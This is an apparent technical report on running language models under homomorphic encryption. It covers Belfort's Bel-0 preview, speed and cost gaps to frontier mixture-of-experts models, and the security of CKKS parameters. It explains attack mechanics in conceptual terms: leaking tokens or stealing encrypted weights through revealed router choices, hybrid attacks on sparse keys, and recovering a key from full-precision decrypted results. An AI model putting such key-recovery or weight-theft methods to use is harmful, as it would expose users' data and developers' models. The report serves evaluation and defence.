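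### Bel-0, the first public encrypted chatbot

Belfort, a spin-off of the Belgian university KU Leuven, released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, Belfort's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), calls it the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and a server with eight B200s runs Llama 3.1 8B on it. According to Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, the server uses the original weights, runs all 32 layers under CKKS at a stated security level of 128 bits, and also chooses each token under encryption. The server can therefore continue without the user's device decrypting anything.

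De Poorter gives the speed as about two tokens a second, while *Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper, gives 1.7. At the lower speed, the longest possible answer takes about half a minute longer.

Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred English words, and the prompt and answer together can total at most 513 tokens. It serves one user at a time and does not remember earlier questions. Belfort chose the short context to keep the prompt and the KV cache compact. A longer context would require splitting them across several ciphertexts, changing the attention calculation and retuning the precision. Each token would then take more computation, so the rate of 1.7 tokens a second applies only to short texts.

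Belfort suggests using Bel-0 for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents or summarising records. With 20-token answers, each request would take about 16 seconds, so the machine could process about 2,200 in ten hours. But most documents and records are longer than a hundred words.

De Poorter also writes that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. This is plausible, since 1.7 tokens a second is 56 times the rate Park and colleagues published. However, Park and colleagues used eight consumer cards, and each new token had to attend to more than 4,000 earlier ones, compared with at most 512 for Bel-0. Bel-0's time to the first token is also impressive, since Jayashankar and colleagues needed 43 seconds for a prompt of 128 tokens on the same hardware.

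Whether Bel-0 was first depends on how the claim is worded. Yu and colleagues had already reported encrypted decoding with Llama-3-8B, and Park and colleagues had generated text from a partly encrypted prompt. Bel-0 is the first such system that the public could try, and by far the fastest.

### Why the preview doesn't protect real data

Every secret key needs its own set of evaluation keys on the server, about 45 GB in Bel-0's case. Uploading a set would take an hour at 100 megabits a second, and a thousand users would need 45 TB of storage. To avoid this, all users of the preview share one secret key. Belfort has published the seed that generates this key, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can read it.

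Belfort says the preview is suitable only for test data. On its chat page, it warns visitors not to submit real sensitive data, but also invites them to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud" and offers sample questions about patients and clients. Some press coverage missed the warning. 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026) contrasts a newspaper report that users can be certain nobody is reading their data with WIRED's finding that the shared key is on Belfort's own server.

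The shared key also makes the demonstration harder to verify. A server that has the key could decrypt the prompt, run the model on the plaintext and encrypt the answer, and the user would see no difference. There is no evidence that Belfort does this. The company says testers have also used Bel-0 with their own secret keys, which would rule out decryption by the server in those tests if the keys never left the testers' devices.

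Individual keys would protect the content of the prompts, but not their timing, size or network address. Bel-0 also gives no proof that the server ran the promised model.

Individual keys would also make the hardware harder to share. Belfort plans to serve several users on each B200, but each has about 180 GB of memory, enough for only four sets of evaluation keys even if it held nothing else. Ordinary network traffic is small by comparison, at about 1.4 MB for a prompt with a 100-token answer.

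### What outside testers found

Nearly all the figures for Bel-0 come from the company. The main outside test was by a WIRED reporter. According to *Belfort Labs dévoile Bel-0, un prototype de chatbot chiffré* (2026), Le Fil IA's automated summary of the WIRED article, some of the answers the reporter got were partly or completely wrong. The summary also says that Bel-0 produces two words a second, compared with about 140 for an ordinary chatbot, and costs more than 600 times as much to run as an ordinary language model. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told WIRED that Bel-0 was a real advance, though mostly for what it promises.

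The wrong answers may have nothing to do with encryption, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that often gets facts wrong. Anyone can download the model, so this would be easy to test by putting the same questions to an unencrypted copy and always choosing the highest-scoring token in both. If the answers matched, the errors would come from the model, but if they differed, the likely cause would be the polynomials or a loss of precision.

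### How large is the gap to ordinary inference?

In a May 2026 survey, Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that encrypted inference takes roughly 10,000 times as long as ordinary inference, and they consider this slowdown the main barrier to practical use. Jayashankar and colleagues' times fit that estimate, but the best later results show a smaller slowdown.

| Comparison | Encrypted | Ordinary | Ratio |
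|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill on one H100, Jayashankar and colleagues | 370 s | 0.03 s | 12,000 |
| Prefill on one H100, You and colleagues | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | 3,200 |
| Speed of the answer for one user, Bel-0 | 1.7 tokens/s | About 140 words/s | About 80 |
| Output per B200, Bel-0 | 0.2 tokens/s | 99,500 tokens/s | 470,000 |

For prefill on one processor, the gap has narrowed by a factor of about four. But Jayashankar and colleagues measured the ordinary time of 0.03 seconds themselves, and well-tuned software could be faster. An H100 can read all 16 GB of the model's weights from memory in about 5 milliseconds. If an ordinary run took only that long, the ratio for You and colleagues would be almost 20,000.

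The ratio of 80 for Bel-0, which seems to show much more progress, measures only how long one user waits for each word. Bel-0 needs eight B200s to produce 1.7 tokens a second for one person, while an ordinary server shares its processors among many people. In *99.5k tps on a B200*, sdan reports 99,500 tokens a second from a single B200 running unencrypted Llama 3.1 8B, a rate that is possible only with many simultaneous requests. Bel-0's rate per processor is about 470,000 times lower.

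Serving several users at once would reduce this gap. Belfort estimates that a shared B200 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar. If renting a B200 costs $5 an hour, that is about 4 tokens a second, still only 1/25,000 of sdan's rate. WIRED's reported 600-fold difference in cost must therefore be relative to an ordinary service that is much less efficient than a fully loaded B200.

The gap has therefore narrowed most for a single user with plenty of hardware. For a service with many users, it is still at least four orders of magnitude. A government that wanted to give thousands of officials access to a model would mainly care about the gap for many users, because that determines how many processors it would have to buy.

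### Small models that are closer to practical use

Much smaller models already run fast enough for some purposes. Kun describes four examples Google has published for HEIR, its compiler for homomorphic encryption. Anyone can download these demonstrations, but Google does not offer them as services to customers.

| Example | Time on one CPU thread |
|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector | 2 seconds |
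| Detector of unusual network traffic | 30 seconds |
| Recommender model | 5 minutes |
| Recogniser of a spoken trigger word | 20 minutes |

The fraud detector has fewer than 20,000 weights and takes 0.5 milliseconds without encryption and about 4,000 times as long with it. That is close to You and colleagues' ratio for Llama-3-8B, which has more than 400,000 times as many weights. The comparison favors the fraud detector because its input fits into one ciphertext and it needs no bootstrapping. Its encrypted time also excludes network transfer, the user's key generation and about half a second of preparation on the server.

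Kun's colleagues have run the encrypted recommender in about half a second on a GPU similar to an H100, compared with 10 milliseconds for the unencrypted version. That is only about 50 times slower, but the unencrypted version ran on a CPU, and the recommender's designers had adapted it to encryption from the start. The larger examples need 60 to 90 GiB of memory, though the models are tiny by language-model standards.

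Apple has put homomorphic encryption into products people use every day. Since 2024, iPhones have used the BFV scheme in Enhanced Visual Search, which recognises landmarks in the user's photos. A neural network on the phone turns part of a picture into a list of numbers, and the phone encrypts the list. Apple's server compares the encrypted list with the lists for known landmarks and returns encrypted scores, which only the phone can decrypt. Another feature, Live Caller ID Lookup, uses the same encryption to identify a caller without revealing the phone number to the server.

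In both cases, the server does only simple arithmetic on the encrypted data. The neural network runs unencrypted on the phone. This works because the network is small and Apple is willing to put a copy on every device.

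## Estimating the distance to a frontier model

Bel-0 produces 1.7 tokens a second with a model of 8 billion weights. The models a beneficiary would most want to use are 60 to 350 times larger and also differ from Llama in ways that matter under encryption.

### How large frontier models are

The largest open-weight model is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and, according to Kimi, accepts up to a million tokens of context. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion weights and the same context length for that model. A.X K2 has 688 billion weights and comes from a South Korean government project for home-grown AI (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Marshall's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) reports 501 billion weights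 for Beam, from the American company Reflection AI.

All four models are mixtures of experts. The feed-forward part of a layer consists of many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so a token passes through only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights.

Kimi K3 has 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and A.X K2 has 61, compared with 32 in Llama-3-8B. Meta's announcement does not include a layer count.

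Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models. Kimi acknowledged when it launched K3 that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, so the open models are only a stand-in for what a frontier developer might share.

### Projecting the speed

Every weight takes part in one multiplication per token, so the simplest projection assumes that running time grows with the number of weights. Muse Spark Open has 102 times as many as Llama 3.1 8B. On the same machines, 1.7 tokens a second would become

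1.7 × 8 / 816 ≈ 1/60 tokens per second,

or one token a minute. The table also shows the time per token if the computer could skip the experts that a token doesn't need.

| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Time per token, all weights | Time for 10,000 tokens, all weights | Time per token, only the weights used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Bel-0) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.6 s | 1.6 hours | 0.6 s |
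| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 37 s | 4.3 days | 1.7 s |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 51 s | 5.9 days | 2.4 s |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 60 s | 6.9 days | 3.1 s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.4 minutes | 24 days | 7.6 s |

Bootstrapping follows a different rule. It refreshes the token's list of numbers, so it depends mainly on how many layers the model has and how long that list is. Suppose Muse Spark Open has 61 layers, like A.X K2, and lists of 8,192 numbers, twice as long as Llama's. If bootstrapping took up all the time, each token would take

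(61/32) × 2 / 1.7 ≈ 2.2 seconds,

and a 10,000-token answer would take about six hours.

This estimate is too optimistic for the same eight processors, because bootstrapping took only 35 to 73% of the time in the runs examined earlier. If bootstrapping accounts for half of Bel-0's time and the other half grows with the number of weights, a token takes about 31 seconds. Matrix products are easy to divide among more processors, but bootstraps have to run one after another. With enough hardware, the wait could therefore approach the lower estimate, though the total computation, and so the cost, would stay close to the higher one.

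### Projecting the memory

Eight B200s together have about 1.4 TB of memory, which is too little to hold Muse Spark Open at 16 bits per weight, even without encryption. The table uses the sizes per weight worked out earlier and assumes that each B200 has 180 GB, all of it used for weights.

| Form of Muse Spark Open's weights | Size | B200s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, 16 bits | 1.6 TB | 10 |
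| Encoded for CKKS, with Cerium's compression | 100 TB | 560 |
| Encrypted, 100-bit modulus, most compact form | 10 TB | 57 |
| Encrypted, 100-bit modulus | 41 TB | 230 |
| Encrypted, 1,400-bit modulus | 570 TB | 3,200 |

Kimi K3 would need 3.4 times as much in every row. The encoded weights take up more space than some of the encrypted ones because Cerium's layout repeats each weight and uses a large modulus. A server that can read the weights could avoid this by keeping the 1.6 TB copy and encoding each part just before using it, but this would take more computation.

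That shortcut doesn't work for encrypted weights. Loading 41 TB from ordinary server memory into eight processors, at 63 GB per second each, would take 81 seconds per token, longer than the minute of computation. The owner would therefore need about 230 processors to hold all the weights in their own memory.

The evaluation keys would grow much less. Their size depends on the encryption settings and the number of rotation distances, so they would probably still take tens of gigabytes.

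Encrypting the weights also makes the matrix products take about three times as long, which could turn one token a minute into one every three minutes, and one week into three weeks. These figures are less certain than those for Bel-0 because they are extrapolated from timings of single matrix products. The only complete run with encrypted weights so far is the tiny *fhe-llm-demo*.

### Why a mixture of experts loses its advantage

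The router's scores depend on the prompt, so they are encrypted, and the computer cannot tell which experts to run. It has to run all of them and discard the unwanted results under encryption. Suppose a layer has four experts, whose outputs for a token are 3, 8, 5 and 1, and the router picks the second. The computer holds this choice as an encrypted list, (0, 1, 0, 0). It multiplies each output by the matching entry to get 0, 8, 0 and 0, then adds these to get the correct output, 8, after running three experts it didn't need.

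The waste is greater in frontier models. Muse Spark Open has 19 times as many weights as it uses per token, and Kimi K3 has 27 times as many. Without encryption, skipping the unused weights makes such models affordable. Meta says that Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, because they are fast enough to read the small part of the model that each token needs. Under encryption, every token needs the whole model. A 10,000-fold slowdown for an ordinary dense model, which always uses all its weights, would therefore become roughly 200,000-fold for Muse Spark Open.

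The computer also has to find the highest scores under encryption. Finding the best of 896 experts by comparing scores in pairs takes ten rounds, and Kimi K3 needs the best 16, in layer after layer. Running the unused experts also adds activation functions and possibly bootstraps, which the estimate of 2.2 seconds leaves out.

For a long prompt, a server could save some of this work by giving every expert room for the same number of tokens. A 128-token prompt in Kimi K3 needs 128 × 16 = 2,048 expert runs per layer, an average of 2.3 per expert. With room for five tokens each, the experts would do 4,480 runs, instead of the 114,688 needed to run every expert on every token. But the server would have to send each encrypted token to the right experts without learning which ones they are, and a token would miss the output of any expert that was already full, which changes the model's answer.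 The method also doesn't help with decoding, which handles one token at a time.

Another option is to reveal the router's choices, which reduces the time per token to the values in the last column of the speed table but leaks a lot of information. There are about 10³⁴ ways to pick 16 experts out of 896, so one layer's choice can carry up to 112 bits, and 17 bits are enough to identify a token. A server that holds the weights could run ordinary text through the model, record which experts each token activates, and compare the patterns with those of the encrypted prompt.

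A beneficiary that runs encrypted weights on its own machine has no reason to hide the router's choices from itself. But the keyholders would have to decrypt those choices in every layer, and a thief could disguise parts of the weights as router scores. With about 90 layers at 112 bits each, the thief would get about 10,000 bits per token instead of 17. For a model with 816 billion weights and Kimi K3's routing, this would shorten the theft from 24 years to about two weeks.

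A developer that wants to share a model under encryption might therefore do better to train a dense one. A dense model with 42 billion weights would need about one-nineteenth as much encrypted matrix work as Muse Spark Open, although it would probably be less capable.

### Long prompts, hidden reasoning and tools

The projections so far assume a short prompt. Bel-0 takes up to five seconds to process 128 tokens. At 102 times that time per token, a million-token prompt would take about 46 days, even if attention took no time.

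Attention makes this much worse because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. A 128-token prompt requires 8,256 comparisons per head, while a million tokens require about 500 billion. The KV cache also grows, and Belfort says Bel-0's cache has to stay in the processors' memory. In *Cachemir*'s layout, the cache for 1,024 tokens of Llama-3-8B takes about 17 GB, so a million tokens would take about 17 TB for each user.

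Newer models reduce this growth for reasons unrelated to encryption. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* describes Kimi K3 as using linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of the keys and values of every earlier token, so only the other 24 need a growing cache. A.X K2 gates the output of each attention head, which reduces attention sinks and so should also reduce the extreme values they cause, but the gate is another function to approximate.

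Many current models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kimi K3 launched with maximum thinking effort as the default, and Marshall reports that Muse Spark Open also defaults to its highest reasoning setting. In a made-up example, Marshall compares a model that fixes a software bug in 10,000 tokens with one that needs 30,000. At one token a minute, the second model would take about two weeks longer. Reflection trained Beam to use fewer tokens per task, which would be even more valuable under encryption.

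The server also can't detect when the reasoning has finished. Either it always generates the maximum number of tokens, which wastes computation, or someone who can decrypt the output tells it to stop, which reveals the length.

A server cannot run a tool, such as a web search or a program, if it can't read the model's request, so the user's device has to decrypt each request, run the tool and send back the encrypted result. An agent that uses tools a hundred times would need a hundred of these exchanges, and each result would make the prompt longer. With encrypted weights, the keyholders would also have to help decrypt every request.

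### What an encrypted token would cost

Belfort estimates 2,800 tokens per dollar when several users share a B200, or $357 per million tokens. Marshall found four providers offering Muse Spark Open, a far more capable model, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that measures inference speeds, puts the cost of running Llama 3.3 70B on a B200 at $0.08 per million tokens when the chip produces 5,994 tokens a second for many users.

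| Model and service | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, unencrypted, on a busy B200 | 0.08 |
| Muse Spark Open, unencrypted, output price | 4.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, encrypted, several users per B200 | 357 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, encrypted, one user on eight B200s | 6,500 |
| Muse Spark Open, encrypted, several users per B200 | 36,000 |
| Muse Spark Open, encrypted, one user on eight B200s | 670,000 |

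The single-user figures are based on a B200 rental price of $5 an hour, and the last two rows are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B multiplied by 102. At these prices, a 10,000-token answer from Muse Spark Open costs about 4 cents without encryption. With encryption it would cost $360 on shared processors or $6,700 on dedicated ones, before any extra cost for encrypted weights.

### Sharing the hardware among users

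Belfort's estimate implies that batching tokens from different users makes each token about 18 times cheaper. Gentry explains in *Encrypted LLM Inference with Batching Across Users* that ordinary services depend on the same method. The server stacks the tokens of many unrelated users into one matrix and multiplies it by the weights, which improves efficiency by orders of magnitude.

If the server can read the weights, it can multiply ciphertexts under different users' keys by the same weights, so it has to load or encode each weight only once. But each user still needs separate ciphertexts, separate bootstraps and about 45 GB of evaluation keys. Users who encrypt under one joint key could share all three, since a ciphertext has room for several users' tokens. However, enough keyholders acting together could then read everyone's prompts.

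Encrypted weights need a joint key if several beneficiaries are to use the same copy. A joint key makes sharing easier, but each beneficiary then has to trust the keyholders with its prompts as well as its access.

### Models designed for encryption

A developer can also choose a design that suits encrypted arithmetic. State-space models replace attention with a running summary, called the state. For each new token, the model multiplies the old state by a factor a and adds a new term s. In *FESC*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built an encrypted version of Mamba-2, a state-space model.

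Updating the state one token at a time would use at least one level per token, which is far too many for a long document. Zhu and colleagues instead combine the updates in pairs. Applying (a₁, s₁) and then (a₂, s₂) has the same effect as the single update

(a₂·a₁, a₂·s₁ + s₂).

Suppose four tokens have the updates (0.5, 4), (0.5, 2), (0.5, 6) and (0.5, 1), where each update multiplies the state by the first number and adds the second. Applied one at a time to a state of 0, they give 4, 4, 8 and 5. The updates can also be combined in pairs. The first two combine into (0.25, 4), and so do the last two. Combining these results gives (0.0625, 5), which takes the state from 0 to 5 in two rounds instead of four. For 2,048 tokens, 11 rounds give the final state, and further rounds give all the states in between.

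The system's running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the running time of standard attention grows with the square of the length. A 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 and in 36 minutes on four, with almost the same accuracy as without encryption. But the system needs the user's computer to help calculate the nonlinear functions, using secure multi-party computation. It also needs fine-tuning to suit the approximations, and it returns a prediction about a document instead of writing text. A beneficiary could use a similar system to sort long records, but that system would not be a frontier model.

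Another possibility is to train a model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, as in the BitNet design. The computer then adds, subtracts or skips each ciphertext instead of multiplying it by a weight. This helps only if the weights are unencrypted. An encrypted −1 looks like any other encrypted number, so multiplying by it takes a full ciphertext-ciphertext multiplication.

All of these designs change the model, and the 2.3-fold speed-up in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* is small compared with a gap of several thousandfold. Larger gains would have to come from using fewer weights and shorter texts.

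### Public text and trusted chips

Encrypting only the end of a prompt, as Park and colleagues did, would help most when the prompt starts with a long public document, such as a legal code. In a mixture-of-experts model, the public tokens would also run through only the experts they are routed to. But every token of the answer would still require the full encrypted computation.

With encrypted weights, the machine can't process text at ordinary speed, even if the text is public. The developer would have to process the text beforehand and send the resulting attention keys and values in encrypted form. This could work for a fixed set of laws or manuals, but not for documents the beneficiary chooses to look up later.

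Secure hardware could take over the steps that CKKS handles badly. A trusted chip would hold the secret key, decrypt the inputs to each nonlinear function, compute the function exactly, and encrypt the result. The model would need no polynomial approximations and no bootstrapping. With only a level or two between refreshes, the modulus could also be much smaller, which would shrink the encrypted weights. Andreoletti and colleagues expect such combinations of cryptography and trusted hardware to be an intermediate stage before full FHE.

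But anyone who extracted the key from the chip could read everything encrypted under it, including the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chip could decrypt the router's scores, but it would then have to reveal which experts were chosen, because the untrusted processors would need that information to run them.

It is also unclear why someone who trusts such a chip would not run the whole model in secure hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system that does this with an H100. The processor proves that it is running in its confidential mode, establishes a key with the user, and decrypts the messages only inside the enclave. This avoids the heavy encrypted arithmetic. Combining secure hardware with homomorphic encryption makes sense mainly if the trusted part is a small, simple chip that both sides can inspect, while the large processors remain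 untrusted.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM*, written in about 2023, the encryption company Zama estimated that one encrypted token needed a billion TFHE refreshes. An ordinary processor could do 200 refreshes for $0.001, taking one second, so a token would cost $5,000. Zama thought a token should cost at most $0.01, which required a 500,000-fold improvement. It expected a factor of at least 2 from smaller models, at least 5 from better cryptography within five years, and 1,000 from special chips planned for 2025, rising to as much as 10,000 with the next generation of chips. On this basis, it predicted encrypted AI within five years.

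The cost prediction came true for a small model, Bel-0, which costs about $0.0065 per token even with one user on eight B200s. But Belfort reached that cost with ordinary GPUs and CKKS. The special chips did not arrive on time, and nobody has published a language-model run even on Intel's Heracles. Much of the apparent gain of nearly 800,000 times also comes from Zama's starting point, a rough calculation for a scheme poorly suited to language models.

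Zama's target of $0.01 per token now looks far too high. It equals $10,000 per million tokens, more than 2,000 times what providers charge for output from Muse Spark Open.

Belfort plans a production release for several users in 2027. De Poorter has announced Bel-1, a model designed for encrypted computing from the start, for the same year. Bel-1 is to have 27 billion weights, and its successor, Bel-2, 70 billion. Belfort expects dedicated hardware to make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

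The cost target is easier to reach than it sounds because a company that runs its own model pays for the hardware even when it sits idle. Renting a B200 at $5 an hour costs $120 a day. At $357 per million tokens, the encrypted service would already be cheaper for a company that needed fewer than about 336,000 tokens a day. This comparison favors encryption because an 8-billion-weight model runs on a much cheaper card, but it could hold for a larger model. The size target is less ambitious, since a model with 70 billion weights would have about a twelfth as many as Muse Spark Open and a fortieth as many as Kimi K3.

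### Whether progress can close the gap

Optimists can point to a fast, well-measured improvement. On eight H100s, the time to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B fell from 295 seconds to 25 in about a year, almost a twelvefold speedup. If encrypted inference kept getting ten times faster every year, Muse Spark Open would go from one token a minute to ten a second in less than three years, and its cost per token would fall to today's unencrypted price in about four.

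Much of this gain came from fixing inefficient software and choosing better methods, and such gains are hard to repeat. Choi and colleagues, for example, found that further tuning could not double the speed of their bootstrap on the same card. Bootstraps that must run one after another also limit speed. At the 10 to 13 milliseconds per layer estimated earlier for eight B200s, 61 layers take 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. Ten tokens a second would therefore need bootstraps six to eight times as fast, or a model that needs fewer of them.

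Frontier models are also growing. Kimi K3 is about three times the size of its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, according to the Chinese news report *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技, 2026). If the largest models tripled in size every year while encrypted inference became ten times faster each year, the net speedup would be only about 3.3 times a year, and reaching ten tokens a second would take more than five years instead of three. Most of the growth is in experts that each token skips, so it adds little computation to ordinary inference, but encrypted inference has to run every expert.

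Faster processors speed up both encrypted and unencrypted inference. In SemiAnalysis's tests, a B200 produced twice as many unencrypted tokens per second as the older H200. A new chip may therefore shorten the wait for an encrypted answer without reducing the slowdown relative to unencrypted inference.

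## Checking that the system is secure

An insecure system gives the same answers as a secure one, even when an attacker can recover the key because the designers chose bad parameters or the keyholders decrypted carelessly. Testers therefore can't tell from the model's output whether the encryption is secure, and have to check each part of the system separately.

### Ring size and modulus

Designers usually aim for 128-bit security. This means the best known attack takes at least as much computation as trying every key of a cipher with 128-bit keys, or about 2¹²⁸ operations.

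The security of CKKS depends mainly on the number of coefficients in each polynomial and the size of the modulus. More coefficients give the attacker more unknowns to solve for. A larger modulus helps the attacker, because the errors can build up further before they hide the answer. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, lists the largest safe modulus for keys whose coefficients are chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1.

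| Coefficients per polynomial | Largest modulus, 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 430 bits | 297 bits | 230 bits |
| 32,768 | 868 bits | 597 bits | 462 bits |
| 65,536 | 1,747 bits | 1,199 bits | 929 bits |
| 131,072 | 3,523 bits | 2,411 bits | 1,866 bits |

The limits apply to the whole modulus, including the extra part that evaluation keys need. The CPU bootstrap described earlier raised the modulus to 1,241 bits, which is already too large for 192-bit security with 65,536 coefficients. Reaching that level would probably require doubling the length of the polynomials, which would also double the size of every ciphertext.

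These limits come from a program that estimates how long known attacks would take. They assume that the attacker cannot exploit the ring structure, and they do not cover keys that are mostly zeros. Research from 2026 has made both points more important.

### Keys that are mostly zeros

Many CKKS systems use a sparse key for bootstrapping, because its few non-zero coefficients keep the unwanted multiples of q small. In the forum thread *The Security of SPARSE_ENCAPSULATED vs UNIFORM_TERNARY*, a user of the OpenFHE library reports gaining about 10 bits of precision this way.

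A sparse key is easier to guess. Suppose only 32 of its 65,536 coefficients are non-zero. In a hybrid attack, the attacker picks half the positions at random and assumes they are all zero. This guess will be right about once in four billion (2³²) attempts. A correct guess halves the number of unknowns, and the attacker can solve for the rest with lattice methods.

The ring structure makes hybrid attacks stronger. Multiplying a polynomial by X shifts its coefficients by one place and flips the sign of the one that wraps around, so (0, 1, 0, −1) becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). Shifting the secret key this way leaves it just as sparse. One ciphertext therefore gives the attacker thousands of related problems that share the same computationally heavy preparation, and the attack succeeds if a guess is correct for any of them.

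*On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) found that this makes sparse keys up to 15 bits weaker than the usual estimates. ML-KEM, a US encryption standard whose keys are not sparse, lost only 2 to 3 bits. Independently, *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026) tested 16 recently published sets of FHE parameters with sparse keys and found that 12 fell below 128 bits of security. On benchmark problems, its attack was 17 to 114 times as fast as the methods in *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2026). *An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a different hybrid attack and put a fast version of BGV up to 18 bits below its claimed security.

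None of this lets anyone read encrypted data today. If a system drops from 128 bits of security to 115, an attacker still needs about 4 × 10³⁴ operations, which would take more than a billion years at a billion billion operations a second. But the drop reduces the safety margin, and further attacks may follow. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recover keys. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to somewhat denser keys, though Bossuat and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind worked only on problems with up to 1,024 unknowns.

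The usual remedy is to use the sparse key only while the modulus is small. The computer switches a ciphertext to the sparse key just before raising its modulus and back to a dense key right after, which adds a little work to each bootstrap. Using a dense key throughout is safer, but the sine polynomial must then cover a wider range, which uses more levels. HomomorphicEncryption.org, the community behind the guidelines, lists advice on sparse keys as a current project on its *Security Guidelines* page. Until that advice appears, a buyer should ask which keys a system uses and whether its designers have taken the 2026 attacks into account.

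### Attacks found by AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices that one of its Claude models had found. The attack applies to some versions of ring-LWE, the problem that CKKS relies on for its security. Three independent researchers confirmed the attack to NPR, according to *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

The attack is a theoretical advance but is still far from practical. For a ring with n coefficients, its running time grows roughly as n to the power of log n, whereas cryptographers had expected exponential growth. Going from 256 coefficients to 65,536 multiplies the exponent in its running time by about four, compared with 256 for an exponential attack. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, estimates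 that breaking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

The new lattice attack does not break any FHE parameters in use, but an improved version may threaten FHE more than ML-KEM. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage only in extremely large rings, and that the standards use rings with 256 to 1,024 coefficients. FHE typically uses 65,536, and CIRG gives no estimate for rings of that size. FHE also has no convenient alternative. Unstructured lattices resist the attack, but with them a 115 MB evaluation key would grow to several terabytes.

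Other recent claims have had less effect. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic puzzles are, led to attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster in theory. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a note written largely by ChatGPT, Smart (2026) works out one such attack on ring-LWE with keys of zeros and ones, and states that it is not practical. In August, a draft paper by Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm that would also have affected FHE. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, fprox later answered no.

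More weaknesses may come to light. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to new encryption because of separate weaknesses that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in actual use.

AI has done more damage to new schemes. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to break eight published constructions, most of them based on lattices. In every case, the flaw was in the construction, and the underlying hard problem remained unbroken. In *Key Recovery from Residue-Confined Errors in the Pradhan CRT-RLWE Construction* (2026), they showed that for some permitted choices of error, an attacker could compute an FHE scheme's secret key from its public key with a single division. Olejnik has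 no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics and credits AI with making this work possible. Several of the fastest methods for encrypted language models are less than two years old, so few people have had time to attack them.

A weakness discovered later in the encryption scheme would hurt the developer more than the user. Most prompts lose their value within a few years, and a user can switch to a new scheme for later prompts. The developer cannot take back encrypted weights that are already on the beneficiary's disks. If somebody breaks the scheme in ten years, the beneficiary can read those weights, although the model may not be worth much by then.

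### How a decrypted result gives away the key

Even with good parameters, the key can leak through the results. In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that this happens with CKKS when someone shares decrypted numbers at full precision.

The toy example shows why. The ciphertext (123, 586) stands for 2, and the keyholder decrypts it to 2.01. If the keyholder sends 2.01 to someone who has the ciphertext, the recipient knows that 123·s + 586 equals 201 modulo 1000. So 123·s equals 615 modulo 1000, and the only solution is s = 5, which is the key. If the keyholder had sent 2 instead, the same calculation would have given the wrong key, 818. The extra 0.01 looks like harmless rounding error, but sharing it reveals the key.

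A user of a hosted service can easily avoid this by keeping the raw numbers private and sharing only the finished text, which does not contain those digits. Zama warns in its software documentation that its standard parameters assume the key's owner will not share decrypted results with anyone. But when the weights are encrypted, the keyholders have to share results, because their role is to decrypt answers for a beneficiary. That beneficiary already has the ciphertexts, and an exposed key would also decrypt the weights.

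BFV, BGV and TFHE have a similar weakness. They round the error away, but decryption occasionally fails, and each failure reveals something about the error. Pelissier's *New Key-Recovery Attacks Against FHE* describes practical attacks on several established libraries, including SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo. The remedy for these schemes is to choose parameters that make failures extremely rare.

### How much noise to add

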